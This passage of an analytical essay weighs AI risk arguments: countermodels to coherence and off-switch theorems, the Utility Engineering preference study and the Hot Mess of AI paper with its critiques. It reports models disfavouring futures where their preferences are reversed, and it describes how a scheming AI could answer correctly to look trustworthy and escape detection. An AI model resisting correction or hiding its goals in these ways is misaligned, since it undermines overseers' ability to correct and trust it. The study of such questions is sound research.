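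Other repairs preserve the theorem, but it no longer provides the reassurance people wanted from it. For example, it may be true that a robot will accept correction if its model of human values is right except where it knows it is unsure. But people wanted an off switch to protect against mistakes nobody had noticed, and this repair assumes there are none. Carey's countermodel is therefore decisive against the reassurance, even if the repaired theorem is true.

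### From possible agents to likely ones

The size of the class a countermodel belongs to is a poor guide to whether to trust or dismiss the countermodel. Policies that assign an arbitrary action to each history vastly outnumber useful ones, but nobody would build such a policy for a long task. Engineers build useful machines all the time, although such machines are rare among possible ones.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems might not become consistent pursuers of goals, partly because systems that optimise one fixed objective have "measure zero" among all systems that change over time. Roughly, this means that a randomly chosen system would never be one. Critics called this argument empty. One of the paper's authors replied that nearly every interesting property is equally rare, so engineers have to work for all of them. That is a fair defence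 of the mathematics, but it also shows that rarity can't predict which properties engineers will achieve.

A better test is whether training, or some other selection process, would produce the countermodel. A twitching robot does nothing useful, so nobody would keep it, and it is an edge case for any forecast about products. Grace appeals to selection when she argues that pressure on agents tends to remove waste. Agents with preferential gaps are more realistic, because Cullen and colleagues have trained small ones on purpose, though this doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them. Carey's robot requires only that a programmer make a sign error, which does happen.

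The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined were mostly light-tailed. In those models, the kind of error the countermodel assumes seems to be the ordinary case, so by this test the catastrophic theorem describes the edge case, where usually the countermodel would. Light tails alone don't make a proxy safe, though.

An example with invented numbers shows how a countermodel can change an estimate of risk. Suppose someone thinks that a coherent AI is certain to be goal-directed, and that a goal-directed AI has a 0.3 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk for a coherent AI is then 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Shah's countermodel shows that the first probability need not be 1. They might now put it at 0.9 if they think training will nearly always produce goals, or at 0.2 if they expect most AI systems to be narrow tools.

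| Chance that the AI is goal-directed | Risk through this route | Total risk if other AI systems have a 0.05 chance of causing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The countermodel only removes the reason for giving the link a probability of 1. Whether the new probability should be 0.9 or 0.2 depends on evidence about how people build AI. Someone who had already put it at 0.9 because of such evidence has no reason to change it.

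The last column covers dangers that don't depend on goals, such as an accident in a power station or deliberate misuse. The 0.3 may also need to change. If only the most capable systems become goal-directed, those systems may be more dangerous than average. If their risk is 0.4, the risk through this route is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 instead of 0.06. Anyone who lowers one number and leaves the others alone is assuming that they are unrelated.

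### Whether trained models have consistent preferences

Researchers have begun to collect evidence about which kinds of agent training produces. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two states it preferred, presenting the options in both orders.

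To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula fitted the larger models better than the smaller ones. Circular preferences became rarer with size too, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle. A model that answered at random would produce a circle in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The larger models also valued gambles at closer to the average of their possible results.

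This is good evidence against the view that language models' preferences are a jumble with no overall order, but much weaker evidence against the countermodels. The twitching robot has no preferences between states of the world, and the study covered only preferences between such states. The results also don't rule out preferential gaps. Mazeika and colleagues made the models answer "A" or "B" and treated confident answers as a sign of complete preferences. To detect a gap, they would have needed to improve one option slightly and check whether a model that had favored neither option now favored the improved one.

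Their formula can even fit an agent with a preferential gap. Suppose a plain egg has μ = 0 and an egg with a dollar has μ = 1, each with a spread of 0.3, while a wedding album has μ = 0.5 and a spread of 10. The formula then predicts that the agent takes the egg with the dollar over the plain egg 99% of the time. Against the album, it takes the plain egg 48% of the time and the egg with the dollar 52%. An observer would see a strong preference between the eggs and almost none between either egg and the album. This is the pattern of a preferential gap, but in the formula it results from noise in the album's utility.

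Models may have these utilities without acting on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but naming a painting takes no planning and has no consequences. Some of the study's most striking results are also indirect. One is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get this figure, the researchers fitted utilities to the model's choices, fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities for each country, and compared the curves.

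The study does bear on the power-seeking arguments, which often treat an agent's goals as a random draw. The larger the models were, the more similar their utilities became, and the more they disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. If such answers reflect what the models would do, a random draw is a poor description of their goals. But the larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, as instrumental convergence would predict. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the models actively resist being changed.

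### Whether their mistakes are consistent

*The Hot Mess of AI* looks at failures instead of preferences. If an AI fails because it has the wrong goal, it should fail in the same way each time. If it is just confused, its failures should be scattered. Hägele and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that always makes the same mistake, to 1, for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

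They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the team also split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter halves. The longer half was more incoherent but about equally accurate.

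Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they showed a noisy trend towards more incoherence. In a separate test, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they got better at aiming for the right point faster than they got better at moving towards it consistently.

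A critique by RobertM, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, attacks the measure with countermodels of its own. A model with very small variance and even smaller bias counts as highly incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken program that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. With squared errors, the point is easy to check:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
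|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| New | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The new model's answers vary 25 times less than the old one's, yet its error-incoherence is higher. The table therefore shows that a model with higher error-incoherence doesn't necessarily behave less consistently. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that a larger share of the new model's remaining error is scatter.

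In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the Hot Mess researchers accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name, that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence, and that the broken program counts as coherent. They revised their blog post, and the current paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had just "incoherence". In Lakatos's terms, they narrowed the claim to what the measurement supports. They still defend the central idea, arguing that scattered failures are less likely to add up to steady pursuit of a bad goal.

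*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning. For some questions, only one answer may have a plausible short argument, while several have plausible longer ones. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model answered them. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues that the single score combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

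The two studies measure different things, so one can find growing coherence while the other finds incoherence that often persists or grows. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each question, which removes much of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues were trying to measure. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. For illustration, if bias² were 0.1 and variance were 1, averaging 32 answers would cut error-incoherence from 0.91 to 0.24. A model can therefore have an orderly ranking on average and still make erratic mistakes on a long task.

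Neither study could easily have detected a schemer. Hägele and colleagues say that consistent pursuit of a hidden goal would appear as bias, which is true on tasks where the hidden goal changes the answer. But a schemer that answers science questions correctly to look trustworthy makes no measurable mistakes on them. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted, and they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve where training rewards the wrong thing. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the trends with size also need to be measured again.

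How much such a result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would be if the AI had no goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of goal-directed systems would give consistent answers about what they prefer, but so would 90% of systems that only repeat opinions from their training text. Someone who began with a probability of 0.5 that a system is goal-directed should raise it only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51 after seeing consistent answers. An experimenter could instead change which actions lead to an outcome that the model says it prefers. A system that pursues the outcome should then change its behaviour, and one that only repeats opinions should not. If 80% of goal-directed systems and 20% of opinion-repeating systems adapted, seeing a model adapt would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8.
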